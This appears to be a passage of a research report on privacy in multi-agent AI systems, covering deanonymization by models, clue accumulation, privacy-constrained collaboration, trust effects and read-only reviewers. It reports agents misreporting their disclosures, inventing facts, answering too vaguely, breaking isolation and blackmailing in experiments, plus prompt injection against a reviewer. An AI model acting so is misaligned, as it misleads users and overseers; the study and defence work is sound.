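$$I(a,b,c) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(a)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(b \mid a)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(c \mid a,b)}$$

If a quarter of the companies in the client's city are in the client's trade, the trade gives an agent that already knows the city only 2 bits, and the three clues leave 16 candidates. But correlation can also make the client easier to identify. If only 1 in 128 of the city's companies is in that trade, the trade gives 7 bits, and the city and trade alone leave four candidates. A shipbroker, for example, is easier to identify in a mountain town than in a port. On average, correlated clues reveal less than the sum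 of what each reveals separately, but they can reveal more about a particular client.

Real people are also easy to single out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a zip code, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87% of the US population. In mobile phone records, four points in place and time, the kind of information a travel itinerary contains, were enough to identify 95% of people.

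The firm can use this arithmetic to decide what to withhold. The web-research agent needs to know the city to find a hotel, but it doesn't need to know about the trade fair. If the agent doesn't know the trade, the other two clues leave it with 64 candidates instead of two.

### Harmless answers that add up

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested how often an outsider can learn a secret by questioning several agents that each hold only part of it. In one scenario, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another has their purchase records, and a third has the insurance claims. By questioning all three, an attacker learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. The attacker can then infer that John is probably worried about his heart, although none of the agents said so.

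The researchers wrote 119 scenarios and tested both harmful and harmless combinations. They gave the attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, a correct plan for what to ask. The results therefore show how much leaks when the attacker already has such a plan, which most real attackers would first have to work out.

They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two main defences. In the first, each agent estimates what the asker already knows and is trying to find out. In the second, the agents share a record of the asker's questions and the answers so far, then vote on each new request and refuse it if any agent votes against. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful cases in which the attacker learned nothing of the secret, and the second is the share of legitimate requests that succeeded.

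| Agents' model | Ordinary reasoning | Reasoning about the asker's aim | Voting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With ordinary reasoning, the attacker got at least part of the secret from the Qwen agents in 68.9% of harmful cases, the same rate at which legitimate requests succeeded. The two rates were also equal for the Gemini agents. These agents apparently did not distinguish between the two kinds of request.

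Reasoning about the asker's aim protected far more secrets, but it reduced successful legitimate requests by about 12 percentage points with Qwen and 13 with Gemini, though only two with GPT-5. Voting caused no reduction by this comparison, although some simpler defences that protected far fewer secrets let more legitimate requests through, up to 76.4% with Qwen.

Patil and colleagues conclude that voting gives the best balance, and voting with Gemini did produce the highest average of the two rates, 79.8%. But with Qwen, a single agent that voted several times did slightly better, and with GPT-5, so did an agent that kept a record of earlier questions. At best, the agents handled both the harmful request and its harmless counterpart correctly in only 61.8% of pairs.

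Both defences also relied on a list of the combinations that would reveal the secret. The law firm would have to realise in advance that city, trade and size identify its client, and it would probably miss some combinations.

Voting has another drawback under a need-to-know policy. Agents share a record of the answers already given, so every voting agent receives fragments of information from the others. A separate program could keep the record and tell each agent only whether it may answer, but Patil and colleagues didn't test that arrangement.

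### When nobody is trying to add them up

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same effect in the ordinary teamwork of their AgentLeak scenarios and found no confirmed case. They examined 172,949 pairs of agents in which neither agent appeared to have the protected fact. They used a model to check whether the two agents' views together revealed the fact, and it flagged 503 pairs. They then checked these by hand and found that 443 contained no evidence of the true fact, while in the other 60 one agent had the fact word for word. Searches for clues within 2,954 single channels and across 3,195 pairs of channels also found no confirmed case.

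The two studies' findings are compatible because their scenarios differed. Patil and colleagues built scenarios in which separate facts could be combined to reveal another, and had an attacker try to combine them. Ogundoyin and Ikram used scenarios that other researchers had written to measure direct disclosure, so two agents' facts might not reveal a third. Some of the protected facts were account numbers, which nobody can deduce from the surrounding details.

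The null result doesn't rule out reconstruction from the combined views of three or more agents, which John's case requires. The researchers describe checking by hand only the pairs that the judge flagged, so the judge could have missed some reconstructions. They acknowledge that other scenarios or strategies might produce a different result.

Agents sometimes combine clues to identify people even when no one asks them to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two small tables that had exactly one person in common, and removed the identities from one of them. The user then asked an innocent question that required both tables, such as whether customers who write product reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 46 of 60 cases, o4-mini in 24 and GPT-5 in 8. When the user asked for the overlap without naming anyone, GPT-5 found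 it in 51 cases.

These rates probably overstate the risk in everyday work. Each table had only ten rows, and the researchers ensured that the shared person's details were distinctive. They also describe their scripted conversations as eliciting a guess at identity, so even the requests that look innocent may have encouraged one. Still, the study shows that an agent can identify someone without the user intending it. A single agent had both tables in its context, so nothing kept the clues separate.

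A system prompt about privacy cut Claude's rate on the innocent tasks from 77% to 7%. Its task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user named a person to find, the prompt cut the rate from 98% to 3%, but the score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because Claude also refused legitimate comparisons. GPT-5's score fell by only 0.05 in that setting.

### Identifying people from scattered details

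Agents can combine clues in their context with what they find on the web. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent identified 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

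The researchers acknowledge that people who publish a link to their real name are easier to find than people who are hiding. Their other tests used fixed sets of candidates, which let them vary the difficulty. In one, they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts and required 90% of the guesses to be right. They found 68.3% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. Singling someone out in the larger set takes about 6.5 more bits of information, which most of the profiles matched in the smaller set evidently contained.

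At the law firm, the web-research agent is the most likely to identify the company, because it can search for companies that fit the clues. The same three clues are less dangerous in the hands of the calendar agent, which can't access the web. A firm that has to give an agent several clues could at least withhold the search tool.

### Identifying people from their writing

A model may be able to name the author of a text without a search tool or a list of candidates. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word passages every time she tried it. The model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

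Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this on a much larger scale. They used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

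Fable 5.2's success depended heavily on how much the person had written online. It was right 69% of the time for Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, compared with 2% for those with none. On the public texts, when it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, so someone using it to unmask people could ignore its less confident guesses.

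A partner who writes a legal column is therefore much more exposed than a colleague who has published nothing. The firm can roughly estimate the risk by asking the model, in a separate session, how familiar each partner's name is. In the study, Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by people with whom it reported no familiarity.

Replacing the partner's name with a pseudonym won't hide her from an agent that also receives a long memo she wrote. Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite texts to disguise their style, which reduced Opus 5.5's and Gemini 4 Argon's success at naming who wrote a set of private peer reviews from about 41% to about 15%. Rewriting did much less to hide well-known authors. Opus 5.5 correctly named who wrote 32 of 34 stories by writers it knew very well, and still named an average of 27.5 after rewriting, because the subject matter identified many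 of them. The firm would do better to send the booking agent a form with dates and a city, which contains no prose to recognise.

Sometimes the agent already has the answer in its context. In an early run, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text they had written. The researchers then ran most of their tests through the models' APIs to keep account details out of the context. An operator who tests whether an agent can identify someone should also check the context for identifying details, because the operator can remove those but can't remove what the model learned in training.

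### What an agent's choices reveal

*AgentTell* (2026), a study of agents that use web browsers, measured how much an agent's actions reveal about its user. In one example, an agent registers its user through a page meant for a specific religious congregation, so anyone who sees that choice can infer the user's religion.

Personal attributes, account settings and connections to particular items leaked most often in these tests, while the names of the user's bank and health provider rarely leaked. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user in its final message that it had disclosed no personal details or account information. An operator who wants to know what an agent revealed should therefore check the record of its actions instead of asking the agent.

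Less obvious traces may reveal little. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared pairs of runs that differed only in the protected fact, and tried to tell them apart from 33 features of the agents' behaviour, such as how often they called tools. Their best result was 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%, and they attribute even that small margin to how they generated the runs. The risk seems to come mainly from choices that make sense only for certain people, such as which registration page to use.

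### Clues that build up in memory

An agent that keeps its memory between tasks can collect clues that never appear together in one task. Suppose the web-research agent looks for a hotel in the client's city in January, finds the trade fair in February and compares meeting rooms in March. If the firm deletes the agent's memory after each task, the agent never has more than 6 bits of information about the client. If the firm keeps the memory, and the agent can tell that all three tasks concern the same client, it has 14 bits by March.

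A fixed label such as "Client A" makes it easy for an agent to connect tasks that involve the same client. A firm could use a new label for each task, though the agent might still connect two trips if both were to the same street.

Ko and colleagues found some evidence that clues accumulate across conversations. They took 30 ChatGPT conversations, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all 30 to an agent with web access. The agent identified one person by combining a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the timing of events. The researchers could confirm this because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people. One success shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often it would.

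Lermen and colleagues provide a better measure of how identification improves with more clues. They split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them using only the films discussed. When the two profiles shared one film, the method found 3.1% of the users, again with 90% of its guesses correct. When they shared ten or more, it found 48.1%.

Neither experiment followed a working agent that wrote and searched its own memory over months. Such an agent would forget some clues and summarise others, so it might infer less than one that receives every conversation at once. But it might also save the details that make a client distinctive, because those are useful for the next trip. Checking the notes one at a time won't catch clues that are revealing only in combination, so the firm has to review the whole memory, or delete it often enough that those clues are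 never stored together.

### When separate agents pool what they hold

The firm can also keep clues apart by giving them to different agents. If the web-research agent has only the city, the booking agent only the trade and the payment agent only the size band, none of them can narrow the client down to fewer than 512 companies. This works only while the agents can't communicate. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and files.

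Agents can pool clues like these in very short messages. If they share a code for cities, trades and sizes, all 14 bits fit into two bytes, less than the word "yes" takes up. Without a code, one short sentence is enough. Limiting message length would do almost nothing to protect the client's name, although it would stop an agent from passing on a whole mailbox.

An operator should therefore treat all agents that can reach one another as a single agent when adding up the clues. By that count, the law firm's three agents have 14 bits between them once they share a folder. If the firm can't be sure that the agents are isolated, leaving out the trade altogether is safer than giving it to a different agent.

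## What do the limits cost?

If the web-research agent doesn't know the client's trade, it is less likely to identify the client, but it also won't mention a trade fair in the same city that the partner and the client might want to attend. Limiting what agents know can make them worse at a task and at working together. It can also lead to more interruptions for people and make it harder for anyone to see what the system as a whole is doing.

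### Working together under privacy rules

*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that work for different owners. Each agent has a private memory and a rule about what it must not disclose. The two have 20 turns to produce something together, such as a table or a document. The law firm's assistant would face a similar task if it had to agree on a meeting time with the client's assistant without revealing the partner's other appointments.

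The researchers ran 100 scenarios with every pairing of four models. For each model that starts the conversation, the figures below are averages over its four partners.

| Model that starts | Requirements met, no rules | Requirements met, with rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, with rules | Tasks completed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7% | 89.6% | 81.8% | 71.3% | 54.3% |
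| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.6% | 71.8% | 51.0% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.6% | 65.8% | 39.3% | 46.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 48.1% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |

The results are more mixed than Park and colleagues' conclusion that privacy rules substantially degrade collaboration. With the rules, the share of requirements met fell by three to eight percentage points. Task completion fell by about ten points when either of the two stronger models started, but rose when either of the weaker ones did. The low figures in the last column can't be compared with results without rules, because an agent with no privacy rule can't break one. They show that agents often completed the task by breaking the rule. When GPT-5.1 started, 17% of scenarios ended with both a completed task and a privacy violation.

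The model that started the conversation had more influence on the outcome than its partner. Clean completion ranged from 18.5% to 54.3% depending on which model started (averaged over partners), but only from about 26% to 44% depending on the partner (averaged over starters). Telling the second agent to propose the structure of the solution didn't consistently shift this influence. A good partner still helped a lot. Llama completed 6% of tasks cleanly with another copy of itself and 43% with GPT-5.1.

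About three quarters of the worst privacy scores came in an agent's first three messages. Other agents were too cautious, and in about 35% of sampled cases they answered so vaguely that their partners kept asking for clarification. In the same sample, 41% of task failures occurred because an agent that couldn't disclose a fact invented one instead of saying it couldn't answer. For the law firm, an invented free afternoon would be worse than a refusal, because the client's assistant might book it.

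These agents held the secrets and were told not to reveal them, so PAC-BENCH measures the effect of asking agents to keep secrets more than the effect of not giving them the facts. Some of the failures might disappear if the agent never held the secret. For example, if a calendar tool returns only free days, the agent has no private details to make vague and less reason to make things up. Park and colleagues also found that agents were worse at obeying rules against repeating an exact value, such as a number or an identifier, than rules against revealing a particular part of their data, and exact values are the easiest facts to replace with stand-ins.

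### When no agent has all the facts

Withholding facts causes a different problem when a good decision depends on combining them. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks. Everyone in a group gets the same basic facts plus a private clue, and the group can find the right answer only by pooling the clues. Human groups often fail because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

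*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for AI agents, five of which come from published experiments with people. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on the same problem, reports that in tests of 15 models, groups still settled on wrong answers when they had enough information between them to find the right ones. Larger models and better reasoners weren't reliably better at pooling their information.

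*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of three on the same bomb-defusal puzzles. In the team, one agent sees the bomb but can't hear, another has the manual but can only make hand signs, and the third can cut the wires but can't see. A single GPT-5.6-Luna agent that had all the information and could cut the wires itself solved 90% of the puzzles, while a team running on the same model solved 41%.

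Across seven models, teams won 49% of their games, and the researchers attributed about 60% of the losses to communication. The facts were divided among the agents, and in 54% of the lost games an agent failed to give a teammate information it needed, for instance by describing the bomb to the agent with the cutters but not to the one with the manual.

Office agents can write to each other in plain sentences, so they should lose much less than agents that have to invent a sign language. The result also depends heavily on the model and its settings. Gemini-3.8-Flash teams won 86% of their games, and Qwen-3.8-Flash teams went from 20% to 60% when the model could reason at length before answering.

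The best reply to these experiments is that an operator can choose where to divide a task. To pay a hotel, an agent needs only the payee and the sum, not the purpose of the trip. Choosing between two trains may require the partner's appointments, the fares and the client's plans, so one agent should have all of those facts. When El Yagoubi and colleagues masked only the fields that a task didn't need, task success fell by less than five percentage points. HiddenBench and Sanzaru instead divide facts that the task requires among the agents.

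### Trust makes agents share more

People share more with colleagues they trust, and agents that cooperate smoothly may do the same. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with one agent that holds sensitive information and another that asks it for help. In one example, a project manager's agent needs only the total payroll for a budget, but an agent that trusts it may send everyone's name and salary.

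The team ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios set in companies, on deep-sea expeditions and in a Mars colony. They set the first agent's trust in the second, $\tau$, to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. A prompt might say that a manager trusts an employee very much or not at all.

Their over-exposure rate (OER) is the share of conversations in which the agent disclosed more than the minimum. If $G_\tau$ is the set of conversations at one trust level, $O_\ell$ is what the agent disclosed in conversation $\ell$, and $A^*$ is the minimum the task needs, then

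$$\mathrm{OER}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|G_\tau|} \sum_{\ell \in G_\tau} \mathbf{1}\bigl(O_\ell \setminus A^* \neq \varnothing\bigr)$$

Authorization drift (AD) measures how much this rate changes with trust. With equal weights, it is the variance of the three rates around their mean:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{\tau} \bigl(\mathrm{OER}(\tau) - \overline{\mathrm{OER}}\bigr)^2$$

A variance doesn't record direction, so the drift has to be read alongside the rates.

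| Model | Over-exposure, low trust | Medium trust | High trust | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |

Over-exposure rose with trust for every model, but by how much is uncertain. The researchers describe trust as a setting that also adjusts how strictly the agent refuses and how much detail it gives, so part of the rise may come from how they defined trust. Their strict version of the measure also counts any sensitive disclosure as excessive. In one scenario, a gold warehouse is on fire and an employee needs the door code to help save the gold. Sharing the code may be the right decision, but it counts as over-exposure under this measure.

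The evidence for the other half of the paradox, that trust helps agents succeed, is weak. Xu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B's task success rose to 0.71 at high trust, from 0.22 and 0.05 at lower levels. These numbers match the model's three over-exposure rates, and the paper cites the over-exposure graph for them. One of the drift figures is also doubtful. The paper gives 0.0296 for DeepSeek on the toolkit LangGraph, but applying the formula to the three published rates gives about 0.009.

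Xu and colleagues then tried two defences on DeepSeek and Llama-3-8B. One splits a secret among several agents, so that reconstructing it takes a minimum number of pieces. At high trust, this cut over-exposure from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama. At low trust, it raised over-exposure from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek and from 5% to 15% for Llama. They attribute the increase to the extra messages, which their measure counts as slight exposure.

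The other defence adds a guardian agent that checks each answer against the rules before it goes out. At high trust, it reduced the rates to 40% and 36%. The guardian has to read the sensitive answer to check it, so one more of the operator's agents holds the secret.

A need-to-know rule avoids much of this problem because an agent's access to a fact depends on whether its task requires it, not on how much the operator trusts the agent. The law firm may trust its payment agent completely, but that agent doesn't need the passport number.

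### Several kinds of trust

In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) respond to the paradox by arguing that it is a mistake to treat trust as one number, because an agent can be polite and cooperative while giving wrong answers. They propose five separate scores for whether an agent makes reliable claims, cooperates, keeps to its role, is accountable to others, and follows the organisation's rules.

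Each score depends on how often the agent passes the relevant checks. If it passes a share $\rho$ of them, and each failure counts $\omega$ times as much as a success, the score settles at

$$T^* = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \omega(1-\rho)}$$

With $\omega = 3$, the score of an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75, and the score of one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13. A low reliability score also lowers the scores that depend on it. The system then combines all five scores, giving most influence to the lowest. With equal weights and the paper's settings, the combined score can't exceed about 1.3 times the lowest score, however agreeable the agent is.

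An agent has a permission, such as to send a message or call a tool, only while its combined score and certain individual scores are above set thresholds. The system recalculates these scores at every step and withdraws the permission as soon as one falls too low.

Nipu and colleagues tested the idea only in a numerical simulation of one agent, with no language model. The simulated agent behaved well for 80 steps, then began making unreliable claims while remaining cooperative. The system withdrew its permission after 3.1 further steps on average. This quick response may mean the threshold was too tight. With the paper's settings, three steps would lower the reliability score only from about 0.75 to about 0.7. The combined score must therefore have been close to the threshold already, and a few honest mistakes might also have led the system to withdraw permission, though the paper doesn't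 report how often that happened.

The scheme is also aimed at agents that become unreliable. An agent that passes every check keeps its permissions, and could still send the whole payroll to someone who asked only for the total. Several kinds of trust are a reasonable basis for deciding what an agent may do, but the operator would still need a separate rule for what information the agent may hold.

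### How often agents have to ask

Systems that track labels block some legitimate work, and the usual remedy is to ask a person. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that researchers have overstated this drawback. Studies usually compare the number of tasks a protected agent completes without human help to the number an unprotected agent completes when it acts freely, but many real products ask the user to approve every serious action.

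The researchers propose two measures that put both kinds of agent on the same footing. One is the total number of human approvals in the tasks an agent completes. The other is the share of all $n$ tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each. If $v_i$ is the number of approvals that task $i$ needs,

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \text{task } i \text{ completed and } v_i \le k\,\}\bigr|$$

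They tested four agents on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every serious action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when labels don't permit the action | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also seals untrusted data in variables | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, the researchers' own design | About 17 | 59.1% |

The last approval figure follows from the 2.9-fold reduction the paper reports. By these measures, using labels takes less work than having the agent ask about everything.

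Prudentia is built on FIDES and enforces the same rules, but its planning model can see the rules and the labels. The model can therefore look for a plan that won't be blocked. It has to justify opening a sealed variable before doing so, and it can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each of which needs trusted instructions. If the user confirms that the email is genuine, the agent can do all ten without asking again, instead of needing ten approvals. The drawback is that one careless confirmation covers all ten actions.

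With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a test in which agents use simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The only legitimate tasks there were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading anything a stranger wrote.

These savings apply more to trust than to secrets. Kolluri and colleagues left out a way to declare private data free to share, because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation. If the law firm's rules forbid sending the client's name to a hotel, the partner would have to approve each exception separately.

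The approval counts are also lower than a user would experience, because they leave out failed tasks. In most of those, the agent kept attempting actions the rules didn't allow, and the researchers assume a person would notice and stop it. They also assume people approve the right things, though they acknowledge that frequent prompts lead people to approve without looking. An operator who wants careful approvals therefore has to keep the prompts rare, which may mean giving up some tasks.

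### What the orchestrator can't see

Need-to-know limits can also hide misuse. Suppose someone who has stolen a login at the law firm asks its assistant to list the client's finance staff, work out the format of their email addresses, write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice and register a web address that resembles the firm's. Each request is ordinary office work, but together they prepare a fraud. If four sub-agents each see only one request, they have little reason to refuse. The orchestrator might recognise the pattern, unless the thief spreads the requests over several sessions.

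The orchestrator also doesn't see most of what its sub-agents learn. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares this with the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who knows more about it. The agent may hide what it is like before getting the job (adverse selection) or what it does afterward (moral hazard).

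The argument has two premises. The first is that sub-agents receive information the orchestrator doesn't, because they have their own prompts, tools and results. The second is that showing the orchestrator everything would take a lot of compute, because it would have to read every tool call and document as well as the sub-agents' reasoning. An orchestrator that read everything would also have little reason to delegate. If an orchestrator and four sub-agents have the same context limit, and each sub-agent fills its own, the orchestrator can hold at most a quarter of what they read. Models also tend to lose track of details in long contexts, and the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect how it reached its answer.

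The researchers say that this gap does no harm if sub-agents report truthfully and share the orchestrator's goals. They think these conditions may not hold, and cite experiments such as one in which models blackmailed an executive. The paper is an argument and contains no measurements of its own. The gap matters even if no agent has goals of its own, because a sub-agent that makes a careless mistake may not know it has anything to report.

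Economists often respond by changing the incentives. In the paper's example, a mine owner can't see whether a worker is making an effort, so she pays him a bonus when he finds gold, and her expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because she can see whether he found gold. Over-sharing usually leaves no such sign. The hotel confirms the room whether or not the booking agent mentioned the sale, so an operator has to read the messages to find out.

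### Need to know in intelligence work

Governments have faced the same choice between keeping information secret and letting people see the whole picture. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission criticised the "need-to-know" culture of the US intelligence agencies. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa. It didn't ask for him to be put on a watchlist until August 2001, a few weeks before he helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The commission objected that the need-to-know principle assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and it urged the agencies to share more.

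Wider sharing also made a large leak possible. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that hundreds of thousands of people could use, and gave them to WikiLeaks. The State Department then cut the network's access to its cable database.

The commission's objection is strongest when nobody knows what they are looking for. An intelligence analyst may find that a visa record matters only after seeing a report from another agency. Booking a hotel is much more predictable, so the firm can list most of the necessary facts beforehand. The objection applies better to searching for misuse, where warning signs may be spread across several agents and sessions.

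The comparison with Manning also has limits. A person who reads everything can remember it and take it elsewhere, whereas an operator can run an agent with no internet access and delete its context afterwards. But an agent is much more likely than an analyst to obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in the material it reads.

### A reviewer that can read but not act

The law firm can therefore give one reviewer, either a person or a separate agent, wide permission to read but no power to act. The reviewer would see the requests, messages and tool calls from all the sessions, so it could connect the list of finance staff with the imitation web address. It couldn't send email, make payments or write to the agents doing the work. If it found something suspicious, it would alert a person.

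An agent in this role could still fall for a prompt injection in the messages it reads. The firm can limit the damage by allowing it only a few fixed answers, such as "no concern" or "check session 14". An attacker might then persuade it to ignore a fraud or raise false alarms, but would struggle to get a passport number out through it. Like the orchestrator, the reviewer also has too much to read. Rauba and colleagues suggest research into audits that start when an agent's behaviour or output looks unusual. Such audits would reduce the reading but miss a fraud in which every step looks normal.

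The reviewer needs records, and those records combine information that the firm deliberately kept separate. The access table gave the web-research agent one fact and the payment agent two, but a full log of their work with the other agents could contain the passport number, the client's name and the purpose of the trip. It would also include every earlier trip whose records the firm had kept. Anyone who broke into the log would learn more than they could from any single agent. Deleting the log early would also cause problems, because the firm might need it to work out which agent made a mistake, or to answer an outsider in Scott Shambaugh's position who wants to know who was responsible.

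The firm could replace the real values in the log with stand-ins and keep the key somewhere the reviewer can't reach. If the same client always appears as "CLIENT_1", the reviewer can still see that the booking agent received a client's name it didn't need. But without knowing who the client was, the reviewer couldn't tell that the hotel's address reveals the client's identity. To check for that, someone would have to look up the real name, and the firm could record each request and require a second person to approve it.
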